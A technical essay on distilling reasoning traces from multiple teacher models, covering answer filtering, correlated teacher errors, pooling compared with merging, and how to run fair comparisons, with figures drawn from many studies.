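Suppose a teacher model writes 100 traces. Seventy have sound reasoning, 5 reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and 25 reach a wrong answer. The answer filter removes the 25 with wrong answers and keeps the other 75, of which 5 (6.7%) have bad reasoning.

More generally, let *a* be the share of traces with sound reasoning and *g* the chance that an unsound trace still ends at the right answer. The flawed share of the survivors is

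$$\frac{(1-a)\,g}{a+(1-a)\,g}$$

In the example, *a* is 0.7 and *g* is 5/30, or one in six. If *g* stays the same on a harder problem where only 10% of the traces are sound, 60% of the traces that pass the filter are flawed. *g* also depends on the form of the question. On a yes-or-no question, an unsound trace has about an even chance of reaching the right answer, which would raise the flawed share in the original example to 18%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guesses almost never pass.

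Hand checks of older models fit this pattern. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, found faulty or incomplete reasoning behind 8% of correct answers on average, but 30% at the hardest level. The rate was also about 30% for problems where only one of 256 attempts reached the right answer. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) used a model trained to score individual steps and found that the rate fell as models became more accurate, but then levelled off at about 20%.

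*Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) reports an extreme case. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, gave the correct final answer to 4 of 50 problems, but its reasoning was wrong in all 4. Some of the problems asked whether something was possible, so a model could correctly answer "no" for a bad reason. Today's teachers are far stronger, and a smaller share of their correct answers probably rests on flawed reasoning overall, but they too will have problems near the limit of their ability, where that share is highest.

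These flaws vary a lot in seriousness, and *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts them into several kinds. At the harmless end, a model finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value. At the other end is the "miracle step", where a model writes several confused lines and then states the correct *x* = 1003 without deriving it. In between are unproven assumptions that happen to be true. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which a model assumed three values of an unknown function and worked from there. It also found that general-purpose models made more unexplained jumps and logical errors on hard problems than models specialized in mathematics, so the share of flawed traces can differ between teachers in the same pool.

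### Whether agreement between teachers is a better filter

With a pool of teachers, another test is to keep a trace only if other teachers reach the same answer. This needs no answer key, but it works well only if the teachers make different mistakes.

If two teachers each get 20% of a set of four-option questions wrong, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of the questions. If they choose at random among the three wrong options, they agree on a wrong answer on about 1.3% of the questions. Both are right on 64%, so about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

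Now suppose the errors have a correlation of ρ. For an error rate of *e*, the chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e)$$

With ρ = 0.47, this comes to 11.5%. If the teachers choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, about 9% of the agreed answers are wrong. That is lower than a single teacher's 20% error rate, but more than four times the rate for independent errors.

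Both figures are measurements. Kim and colleagues found the 60% rate by comparing 71 models on one public leaderboard, where chance would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42% against a chance level of 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

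Liu's average was 0.47 for models from different families, 0.52 for Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.68 for repeated samples from one model. This order is expected, but the advantage of using different families is less reliable than the averages suggest. It came entirely from two of the five benchmarks, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. On the other three, the Qwen models' errors were slightly less alike than those of the mixed group.

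Other studies agree that shared errors are common, though the rates vary with the task:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, and pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other pairs.
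- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of this is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the study puts the usual figure for people at 0.1 to 0.3.

Averaging *N* numerical estimates whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent, by a standard formula, to averaging *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.59, thirty estimates from different models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent estimates. Thirty from the same model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.91 in that study, are equivalent to about 1.1.

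A developer may be able to find teachers that share fewer mistakes by comparing how they write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and used a compression program to measure how similar each pair's writing was. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike. Even the pairs that wrote least alike therefore shared more errors than chance would explain. How similar the answers were in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139).

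In mathematics with open-ended answers, agreement is a very good filter. When all four models in Liu's main panel agreed on a MATH-500 answer, which happened on 85% of the problems, they were right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. Since six unanimous answers were marked wrong, the panel must have been unanimous on only about 26 of the 198 questions. Counting the two misread answers as correct still leaves about 15% of the unanimous answers wrong. In one physics problem, all four models represented a particle accelerator in the same way and got 2,500 revolutions, but the answer key had 3,536.

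Agreement among the teachers is mainly useful where no answer key exists. When Liu used the panel's agreed answers to select a student's own solutions for fine-tuning, students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters got most of the gain that a real key gave. For code without tests, a developer can run the teachers' programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. In Liu's experiment, programs passed hidden tests 95.2% of the time when all the panel's programs gave the same outputs, and 52.9% of the time when they didn't. Essays, advice and long-range forecasts often contain nothing precise to compare, so developers have to rely on format checks and a model judge.

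When a problem has an answer key, agreement adds little as a filter, but low agreement can still be a warning sign. If only one trace out of dozens reaches the keyed answer, that trace deserves a closer look, as the Minerva figures suggest. Requiring agreement also removes the problems on which the teachers differ, which are usually the hard ones.

### How much the errors hurt the student

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested what a student model needs from traces by damaging them. They altered 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview in various ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They also trained it on an equal number of traces with wrong answers. The average in the table covers four mathematics tests, including AIME 2024.

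| Training traces | Average score | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2 | 36.7 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5 | 13.3 |

Traces with wrong answers gave the student two thirds of the gain that correct ones did. Most of the difference comes from three AIME problems, so the true loss may be smaller. Shuffling the steps eliminated the gain entirely. An answer filter would have kept all the shuffled traces, because they still ended in a correct solution, and rejected the far more useful traces with wrong answers.

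Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison in October 2026 with more data and several students. Their teacher, Qwen3-4B, generated 16 traces for each of 3,000 problems. Of these, 22,222 were correct and 25,778 were wrong. Students trained only on the wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones, and kept 94.7% of the gain over the untrained models. The result was similar with a Gemma model as the teacher. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B. Under the standard loss, it scored 26.7% with wrong traces and 29.2% with correct ones, losing about a fifth of its gain.

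Yu and colleagues argue that this happens because students mainly learn reasoning behaviour from the traces, such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation, and learn few facts. One of their tests, which reused the students' training problems, supports this well. If the students had memorized the wrong answers, their scores should have collapsed, but the 4-billion-parameter student's score rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, only slightly below the 36.4% of its counterpart trained on correct traces.

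The wrong traces in these experiments were often nearly right, though. In Yu and colleagues' example, the teacher had to multiply a long chain of fractions in which almost everything cancels. Its trace had the right pattern but started counting at 2 instead of 1, which gave 503/2 instead of 502. Training on such a trace is quite different from training on nonsense, and Yu and colleagues limit their conclusion to local errors like this one.

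Guha and colleagues also found no clear benefit from filtering answers. They generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and trained on 31,600 of the remaining answers. Random selection averaged 64.8% in mathematics, while verification by a GPT model averaged 61.4%. Filtering by majority agreement didn't help either. Some filters did better in programming and science, but none clearly beat training on everything. One possible reason is that verification removes hard problems along with the bad answers.

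Some evidence does favor filtering. Lei, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration*, sampled traces from Gemini 1.5 Pro with six kinds of prompt, kept those with correct answers, and had a model judge remove those with invalid steps. Without this filtering, their Mistral student's average score fell from 69.8 to about 66, and their Gemma student's fell from 69.6 to 56.1. The Gemma figure overstates the effect, because most of the drop comes from one test on which that student's score also collapsed when the researchers kept the filter and removed a different part of their method. On the other two tests it still lost about 10 points. Most of the tasks had a few fixed options, where bad reasoning often reaches the right answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the answer check from that of the judge.

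The answer filter catches almost no unsound traces when the teacher saw the answer before writing them. Developers show a teacher the answer to get traces for problems it can't solve. Every such trace can end correctly, so *g* in the formula above is close to 1. If 30 of 100 traces are unsound, nearly all 30 get through.

*Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested methods of this kind on questions that require combining facts from several documents. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, the dataset used for training, and on a second dataset, 2Wiki.

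| Training | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Answers only, no traces | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| The student's own traces with correct answers | 42.6 | 52.1 |
| STaR, which adds explanations written with the answer in view | 51.0 | 61.3 |
| Traces revised or repaired, then screened | 58.4 | 68.6 |

On MuSiQue, the student did better with no traces than with STaR's traces or its own correct ones. The best method also showed the answer to the model that repaired failed traces, but it then checked whether a frozen copy of the student could use the repaired trace to recover the answer. A model that sees the answer can therefore still produce useful traces if something other than the answer filter screens them. The methods differ in several ways, so the table can't show how much of STaR's shortfall comes from unsound explanations.

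Nearly all of these experiments score students only on final answers. A student that learned to jump to conclusions could still score well, just as a flawed trace can pass the answer filter, because unsound reasoning can reach a correct answer. The finding that errors do little harm is therefore well supported for accuracy in mathematics, but much less so for the soundness of the student's reasoning.

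### How filtering changes the pool

Filtering also changes how much each teacher contributes. Suppose two teachers each write four traces per problem for 1,000 problems, 500 easy and 500 hard.

| | Stronger teacher | Weaker teacher | Weaker teacher's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces before filtering | 4,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| Correct on easy problems | 2,000 (100%) | 1,400 (70%) | 41% |
| Correct on hard problems | 1,200 (60%) | 200 (10%) | 14% |
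| Traces after filtering | 3,200 | 1,600 | 33% |

The pool began evenly split between the two teachers and ended at two to one in favour of the stronger one. On the hard problems the ratio is six to one, so the student gets few examples of the weaker teacher's approach where a second approach might be most useful. A length limit can cause a similar shift by cutting off a long-winded teacher's traces on its hardest problems, and so can a judge that favours models from its own family.

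Sampling the weaker teacher until it has as many traces as the stronger one evens out the counts, but it doesn't lower the flawed share of the weaker teacher's correct traces. Tian and colleagues sampled this way, repeating every query until all three teachers had passed. The flawed share is highest on the problems that a teacher rarely solves, and raising the weaker teacher's 200 traces on hard problems to 1,200 would also multiply the flawed ones by six. Capping the stronger teacher at one or two traces per problem avoids adding flawed traces, but it makes the pool smaller.

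Another option is to keep some of the weaker teacher's wrong traces on hard problems. When Yu and colleagues had only 512 correct traces, adding five wrong traces for each correct one raised a small student's average score from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew, so keeping wrong traces makes most sense for subjects where correct ones are scarce.

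## Mixing all the traces together, compared with using the best single teacher

Plain mixing doesn't reliably beat the best single teacher. In one detailed comparison, it won in two of six settings and lost in the other four, mostly by margins that chance could produce. Mixing was still a fairly safe choice for a developer who can't test the teachers first, because it usually did at least as well as the average teacher.

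### Four teachers and three students

Shen, Qin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Merge-of-Thought Distillation*, using plain mixing as a baseline for their own method. They took 200 problems from each of two open mathematics datasets, BOBA and S1K. Four teachers (QwQ, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1) each answered every problem 16 times. For each teacher, the researchers kept one randomly chosen correct trace per problem and dropped the problems that the teacher never solved. That left 191 to 198 traces per teacher on BOBA and 161 to 169 on S1K. Pooling all four teachers' traces gave 781 for BOBA and 662 for S1K.

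The students were Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters, all of which could already reason well. Each score in the table is the average of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with 16 attempts at every problem. The last column shows Shen and colleagues' method, Merge-of-Thought.

| Problems | Student | Untrained | Best single teacher | Pool | Merge-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOBA | 8B | 71.46 | 71.88 (QwQ) | 72.50 | 74.48 |
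| BOBA | 14B | 74.59 | 76.98 (Qwen3-235B) | 75.94 | 78.13 |
| BOBA | 30B | 75.77 | 78.65 (Qwen3-235B) | 76.67 | 80.63 |
| S1K | 8B | 71.46 | 72.09 (QwQ, tied with Qwen3-32B) | 73.23 | 74.59 |
| S1K | 14B | 74.59 | 76.57 (QwQ) | 76.26 | 78.65 |
| S1K | 30B | 75.77 | 77.61 (Qwen3-235B) | 76.46 | 79.17 |

On both sets of problems, training on the pooled traces gave better results than the best single teacher for the 8B student and worse results for the other two. Compared with the average of the four single teachers, the pool scored 1.2 to 2.9 points higher for the two smaller students and about the same for the largest. Much of that lead is due to R1 pulling the average down, since every student trained on R1's traces alone finished below its untrained score.

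Some of the gaps are tiny. The two AIME tests have 60 problems between them, and each student attempts every problem 16 times, so each score is based on 960 attempts. On BOBA, the 8B student got 696 right after training on the pool and 690 after training on QwQ's traces. The 30B student got 736 right with the pool and 755 with Qwen3-235B. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a score near 72% would have a standard error of 1.4 points, and the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 2 points. The real standard errors are somewhat lower, because the students solve many of the problems every time or never. But they don't include the variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from repeated attempts by one trained model.

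The paper reports the untrained 30B student's average as 75.32, 75.77 and 77.09 in different places, which gives a sense of how noisy the scores are. The highest figure may come from a longer output limit, but if it is the right baseline, training on either pool made this student slightly worse.

### How picking the best checkpoint affects the result

Shen and colleagues saved each model every 50 steps, up to 250, and reported the checkpoint with the highest test score for each method. Choosing checkpoints by test score inflates all the results, but it favors the best single teacher over the pool, because the pool's result is the highest of five scores and the best single teacher's is the highest of twenty, five for each of the four teachers. If all the checkpoints were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of five would be about 1.2 points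 too high on average, and the highest of twenty about 1.9. The best single teacher would then score about 0.7 points higher than the pool without being any better. The actual bias is smaller, because R1's checkpoints scored too low for any of them to be the highest.

At the last checkpoint, the pool beat the best single teacher in three of the six settings instead of two, though never by more than 0.6 points. But the reported scores understate one of the pool's losses. For the 30B student on BOBA, Qwen3-235B's first checkpoint averaged 79.07, above the 78.65 in the table, so the pool lost by 2.4 points.

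Some of the pooled runs may also have stopped too early, while the single-teacher runs had time to overfit. After 50 steps on the BOBA pool, the 8B student had fallen to 64.79, almost 7 points below its untrained score. It then recovered and reached its best score at the last checkpoint. With Qwen3-32B as the only teacher, the same student peaked at step 50 and lost 3 points by step 250. Every run processed 64 traces per step, so in 250 steps a student saw each trace about 20 times when training on the pool and about 80 times when training on one teacher's traces.

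### Why a pool might suit small students better

Shen and colleagues suggest that a larger student is closer to its teachers in ability, so it learns mostly from the teacher it already resembles, and the other teachers' traces act as noise. They add in an appendix that QwQ, Qwen3-32B and R1 were not clearly stronger than the 30B student, which left Qwen3-235B to dominate the pool. (The same appendix states that the pool typically wins at 14B too, which contradicts the scores.)

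Their own results fit this explanation poorly. Qwen3-32B alone raised the 30B student to 78.54 on BOBA, almost level with Qwen3-235B's 78.65, so a teacher doesn't have to be much stronger than the student to be useful. R1, the more obvious cause to consider, doesn't explain the results well either. As the only teacher, R1 hurt the 8B student most, lowering its BOBA score by 7.5 points, yet the 8B student was the one for which the pool beat the best single teacher. The gaps are small enough that there may be no real trend with size.

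*Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), a developer's report on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, also found that traces from several teachers gave lower scores than the best single teacher's traces. The mixture raised the entropy of the student's output, meaning that the student spread its probability over more possible next tokens. The researchers attribute this to conflicting reasoning styles. Their finding concerns mixing across subjects such as mathematics and programming, so it seems to count against assigning a different teacher to each subject, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Super. They give no figures, so the size of the loss is unknown.

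### Averaging the students instead of pooling the traces

Merge-of-Thought keeps the teachers apart during training and combines what the student learned from them afterwards. It has four steps.

1. Make one copy of the student for each teacher.
2. Train each copy for 50 steps on its own teacher's traces.
3. Average the copies, weight by weight, into a single model.
4. Start again from the averaged model, for five rounds in all.

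With *K* teachers, and $\theta^{(t,k)}$ for the weights of the copy trained on teacher *k* in round *t*, the averaged model is

$$\theta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta^{(t,k)}$$

Every copy in a round starts from the same weights $\theta^{(t-1)}$, so this is the same as averaging the changes that the teachers caused:

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\theta^{(t,k)}-\theta^{(t-1)}\right)$$

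Suppose that training on each of four teachers raises some weight by 0.4. The average change is then also 0.4. If only one teacher's traces raise the weight by 0.4 and the others leave it unchanged, the average is 0.1, and if two teachers' traces raise it by 0.4 and two lower it by 0.4, the average is zero. Shen and colleagues hope that good reasoning habits are common to all the teachers and survive the averaging, while each teacher's quirks fade.

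Plain mixing also averages the teachers' influence. If each copy took only one step of ordinary gradient descent before the merge, the result would be the same as one step on a pool that weighted the teachers equally. The two methods differ because each copy trains separately for 50 steps before the merge, long enough to adapt to one teacher's way of writing.

Merge-of-Thought had the highest score in all six settings, beating the best single teacher by 1.2 to 2.6 points and the pool by 1.4 to 4.0. Winning every time is more convincing than any of the individual gaps, but the method also used four times as much training. Four copies trained for 50 steps in each of five rounds, for a total of 1,000 steps, compared with 250 for every other method. Averaging models can also improve them by smoothing out the randomness of training, even when there is only one teacher. Shen and colleagues don't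 report running the same procedure on four different sets of QwQ's traces, which would be needed to separate these effects.

When Shen and colleagues removed R1 from the merge, the students on BOBA lost 0.62, 0.21 and 0.42 points, in order of student size. They take this as proof that R1 contributed something useful despite being a bad teacher on its own. Those losses amount to 6, 2 and 4 attempts out of 960, so a safer reading is that merging made R1 harmless. The 30B student scored 79.17 with only QwQ and Qwen3-32B merged, compared with 80.63 with all four teachers.

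Merging also did less damage to other abilities. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the 30B student's score fell from 83.76 to 80.44 after learning from the best single teacher on BOBA, but only to 83.54 after merging. The comparison leaves out the student trained on the pooled traces.

A rival team got more mixed results with Merge-of-Thought. *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two Qwen2.5 students and a Llama-3.1-8B student, with four teachers from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek lines. All three students improved on MATH500, by 3.6 to 4.8 points. But the Llama student scored lower than it did with ordinary single-teacher distillation on five of six tests, including MATH500 (50.8 against 52.6).

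Cui and colleagues argue that the averaging cancels useful changes along with the quirks, as in the example where two teachers pull a weight up and two pull it down. Their own method weights the teachers differently for each training example, and it beat Merge-of-Thought on all six tests with every student. The retest isn't neutral, because they were comparing Merge-of-Thought with their own method. Still, three of the four teachers Shen and colleagues used were Qwen3 or QwQ models teaching Qwen3 students, which is an easy case for a method that depends on the teachers agreeing.

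### Adding more teachers

*Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) tested whether adding more than one extra teacher helps further. It used TinyLLM, an earlier method in which the student learns to predict both the correct answer and every teacher's explanation of it. The students were Google's FLAN-T5 models with 77, 248 and 783 million parameters, far smaller than Shen and colleagues' students. The table shows their average accuracy on four multiple-choice datasets covering elementary science, riddles and biomedical research.

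| Training | 77M student | 248M student | 783M student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no explanations | 43.52 | 53.12 | 63.18 |
| FLAN-T5 xlarge as the only teacher | 40.45 | 53.59 | 62.50 |
| Llama 2-chat added | 42.61 | 55.33 | 63.61 |
| BioMistral-7B added | 40.58 | 53.13 | 62.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B added | 41.45 | 52.76 | 62.53 |
| Best single teacher for each dataset | 41.47 | 54.23 | 62.76 |

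All three students did best with two teachers and did worse with three. Two teachers also beat the best single teacher by about a point, even though the single-teacher baseline uses whichever teacher was best on each dataset. With four teachers, the smallest student matched that baseline and the other two fell below it. The decline was modest, however, and only the 248M student did worse with four teachers than with FLAN-T5 xlarge alone.

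The researchers attribute the decline to conflicts between the teachers' explanations. They kept the total weight of the explanations constant, so adding teachers didn't reduce the relative weight of the answers. But they always added the teachers in the same order, so the effect of having more teachers can't be separated from the effect of which teachers were added. The third teacher, BioMistral-7B, is a biomedical specialist that got only 23% of the riddles right. The two larger students lost almost 3 points on riddles when it was added, but a different third teacher might have helped.

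The explanations were also of doubtful value. The smallest student did better without explanations than with any combination of teachers, and the largest benefited from explanations only with two. Modern reasoning traces, which can be thousands of tokens long, have much larger effects, so these results are weak evidence about pooling them.

### Combining the explanations into one

The study's proposed fix is "knowledge purification", which replaces the teachers' several explanations of a question with a single one. In the most literal version, GPT-4 reads all the explanations and writes a combined one. Averaged over two, three and four teachers, students trained this way scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than with TinyLLM. The loss came from the two-teacher case, where scores were 1.4 to 3.1 points lower. With three or four teachers, they were higher by less than a point. The versions that worked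 keep only one teacher's explanation for each question. With four teachers, the best of these versions raised the largest student's score from 62.53 to 67.55.

Merging long traces can sharply reduce a student's accuracy. Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, had GPT5-mini merge complete traces from three reasoning models into one. Training on the merged traces lowered their students' scores on AIME 2024 from 51%–72% to 8%–13%. The merged traces reached the right answer more often than the best whole traces (91.2% against 84.8%), so filtering for correct answers would have favoured them. But GPT5-mini had compressed the reasoning into short solutions with little of the exploration and checking that the students needed to learn.

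### What a fair comparison needs

Shen and colleagues' pool had four traces for most problems, while each single teacher supplied only one. More solutions per problem can help even without more teachers. Chaabane and colleagues found that 12 solutions per problem worked better than 4 or 8, especially on hard problems. A fair test therefore needs a control in which the best single teacher writes as many traces per problem as the pool contains. Shen and colleagues already had 16 responses to each problem from every teacher, so for most problems this control would have needed more training but no new traces.

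Yun and colleagues come close to such a control. They collected 12 traces for each of 817 problems twice, once from three teachers and once from QwQ-32B alone at three sampling temperatures. QwQ-32B then scored the traces, and one per problem was selected for training. Across two years of AIME, three students averaged 59.8% with three teachers and 60.0% with QwQ-32B alone, so the extra teachers didn't improve the average score when the number of samples was equal. However, QwQ-32B may have scored traces like its own higher, and training on one selected trace per problem doesn't test plain mixing.

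A newer study that kept the number of traces equal found a large benefit from more teachers. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, fine-tuned students on solutions to logic puzzles and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. In one comparison, the student saw 12 solutions to each puzzle, either all from one teacher or one from each of 12. The student with 12 teachers later solved more puzzles from a different collection. In another, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 65.1% on MATH500 with 12 teachers and 34.1% with one. Both versions had the same reinforcement learning on mathematics before the test.

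The single teacher in these comparisons was the first on a fixed list, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from R1. It may have suited the students badly, and 34.1% is low enough to suggest that it did. In that case any second teacher would have helped by diluting the first. The FLAN-T5 experiment has the opposite problem, since the teachers added later may have been the bad ones. Zhang and colleagues also compared the 12 teachers with a larger single teacher, Qwen3-14B, and the 12 did better again, but the two training recipes differed in more than their teachers. A pool can easily beat a single teacher if nobody has looked for a good one, so the comparison needs a separate training run for each teacher in the pool.

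The datasets can also differ in how their traces were made. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), a report on a model for telecommunications, compares a single-teacher dataset with a multi-teacher one of the same size. After reinforcement learning, the multi-teacher student scored 75.0 on a set of telecom mathematics problems, and the single-teacher student scored 65.2. The report attributes the gap to the variety of teachers. However, the single teacher wrote generic reasoning, while the multi-teacher dataset used methods matched to each type of task, so either difference could explain the result.

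The mixed pool can also differ from the best teacher's traces in which problems it covers and how many tokens it contains, and both differences are easy to overlook. If an answer filter removes the problems that each teacher failed, the pool may cover problems that the best teacher never solved, and the student may benefit from those problems instead of from the variety of teachers. Restricting every run to problems that all the teachers solved avoids this, but it removes the hardest ones. If the best teacher averages 12,000 tokens per trace and a second one 4,000, as in the earlier example, an even split of a thousand traces contains 8 million tokens, compared with 12 million for a thousand from the best teacher alone. Matching the tokens would take 750 traces from each teacher, or 1,500 in all. When the teachers differ this much in length, no even split can match both the number of traces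 and the number of tokens, so it's best to run the pool once with each matched and see whether the conclusion holds.

The next table sets out a test with four teachers and 1,000 problems that all of them can solve. The scores are invented.

| Training set | Traces per problem | Total traces | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best teacher, one trace per problem | 1 | 1,000 | 60 |
| Best teacher, four traces per problem | 4 | 4,000 | 63 |
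| Pool, one trace per problem from each teacher | 4 | 4,000 | 64 |
| Pool, each teacher covering a quarter of the problems | 1 | 1,000 | 59 |

The larger mixed pool scores 4 points higher than one trace per problem from the best teacher, which is the comparison Shen and colleagues made. The second row shows that 3 of those points come from having more solutions and only 1 from the extra teachers. At one trace per problem, mixing lowers the score by a point, because three quarters of the traces come from teachers that suit the student less well.

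The developer should use the same number of training steps for every run, and do at least one longer run on the pooled traces to see whether the model is still improving. They should choose the best teacher and the best checkpoint on a separate set of problems and use the test only once, at the end.

Each run also needs repeating with different random seeds, because the seed changes the order of the traces and so the finished student. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of *n* runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ points. A gap then has to reach about 1.6 points to be twice its standard error with three runs of each method, or 1 point with eight. The pool's lead for the 8B student on BOBA was 0.62 points, which would take about 21 runs of each method to meet the same threshold.

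## What different solution paths add

Training on varied solutions usually helps a student model more when it gets several attempts at a problem than when it gets one. The variety can come from more problems, more samples from one teacher, or more teachers. Simply mixing traces from different teachers wastes some of the variety between them, because the student tends to use the same approach each time it attempts a problem.

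### More problems

More kinds of problem don't always help. Guha and colleagues ranked sources of programming questions by how well a student did after training on each source alone. They then built sets of 31,600 examples from the top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sources. The students averaged 39.9, 41.3, 38.6, 37.0 and 36.4 across eight benchmarks, so two sources worked best. However, the test can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quality, because every source they added had ranked below the ones already in the set.

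*NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing 10,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions in many fields. A Llama-3.1-8B student averaged 42.4 on four tests when trained on traces spread evenly over topics, compared with 46.4 when trained on randomly chosen traces.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of puzzle types and the number of teachers while keeping the number of traces fixed. After reinforcement learning, they measured a 4-billion-parameter student's pass@64 on puzzles from another collection. Increasing the number of puzzle types from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points, and less than half a point when the student had twelve teachers. Increasing the number of teachers from one to twelve added about 18 points, though this probably overstates the benefit, given the doubts about the single teacher. Each figure comes from a single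 training run.

### More samples from one teacher

Guha and colleagues also compared 1, 4 and 16 answers per question, again with 31,600 examples in total, so the set with 16 answers per question had only about 2,000 questions. Students trained on science data averaged 34.9, 35.5 and 36.0 overall (each the mean of three runs that treated duplicate questions differently). The differences were also small for programming data, and for mathematics the best set had four answers per question. Guha and colleagues chose 16 for their final dataset because it let them make the most examples from the questions they had.

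But repeated samples often follow the same path. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) took 1,600 mathematics problems from that dataset, each with at least ten usable solutions. For 58% of the problems, a model judge classified all the solutions as using essentially the same strategy.

To find solutions that do differ, Ju and colleagues had a model summarize each one in three to five steps. They then matched every step of the shorter summary to the most similar step of the longer one and averaged the distances:

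$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{j}\bigl(1-\cos(a_i,b_j)\bigr)$$

Here *m* is the number of steps in the shorter summary, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are vectors that represent the meaning of each step. A pair of solutions gets a low score if one only spells out the other in more detail. When the researchers used the score to pick the two most different solutions to a problem, a separate judge found that the strategies differed 53% of the time, compared with 27% for random pairs.

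Ju and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 300 traces, with either one trace for each of 300 problems or three for each of 100 problems. The table shows the model's scores on the hardest problems in MATH500.

| Problems | Solutions per problem | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, random | 1, random | 49.26 | 77.43 |
| 100, random | 3, random | 49.07 | 77.24 |
| 100, random | 3, chosen to differ | 50.93 | 77.43 |
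| 100, chosen for varied solutions | 3, random | 49.81 | 78.36 |
| 100, chosen for varied solutions | 3, chosen to differ | 52.61 | 79.29 |

Training on three random solutions per problem worked no better than training on one. The student improved most when the problems had several real solution paths and the training set included them. The gain at pass@16 was about two and a half problems out of 134, which is suggestive at best, but the average gain over three benchmarks was a larger 2.8 points. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on varied solutions still led by 4.5 points at pass@1 and 3.0 at pass@16 on the same 134 problems.

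*NaturalThoughts* examines variety within each trace. Li and colleagues had a model list the strategies in every trace, such as checking a result, backtracking or exploring an alternative, and then favoured traces with five to eight different strategies. With 10,000 examples, this raised the Llama student's average from 46.4 to 47.3 and was the best of their three ways of selecting for variety. They report that selection helps less as the data grows. Their Qwen student's gain did fall, from 0.7 points with 10,000 examples to less than 0.2 with 500,000, but the Llama student's rose slightly, to 1.4. Using ten times as many random examples helped the Llama student far more than selection did, adding almost 4 points.

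Zhang and colleagues also tested variety among traces from a single teacher, a Qwen3 model. They used simple rules to label each step of a trace as a computation, a check, a change of direction and so on, then turned the sequence of labels into a numerical fingerprint. They selected one set of traces with widely spread fingerprints and another with similar ones. After identical reinforcement learning, the student trained on the varied set scored 3.4 to 6.2 points higher at pass@8, averaged over ten mathematics benchmarks. Most developers wouldn't deliberately choose similar traces, so they would probably gain less. On three public datasets, selecting for variety also beat random selection and four other selection methods every time, with scores 1.2% to 10.8% higher.

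### Why pass@k can rise without pass@1

Pass@1 depends only on the student's average success rate, while pass@k also depends on how its successes are spread over the problems. If a student solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

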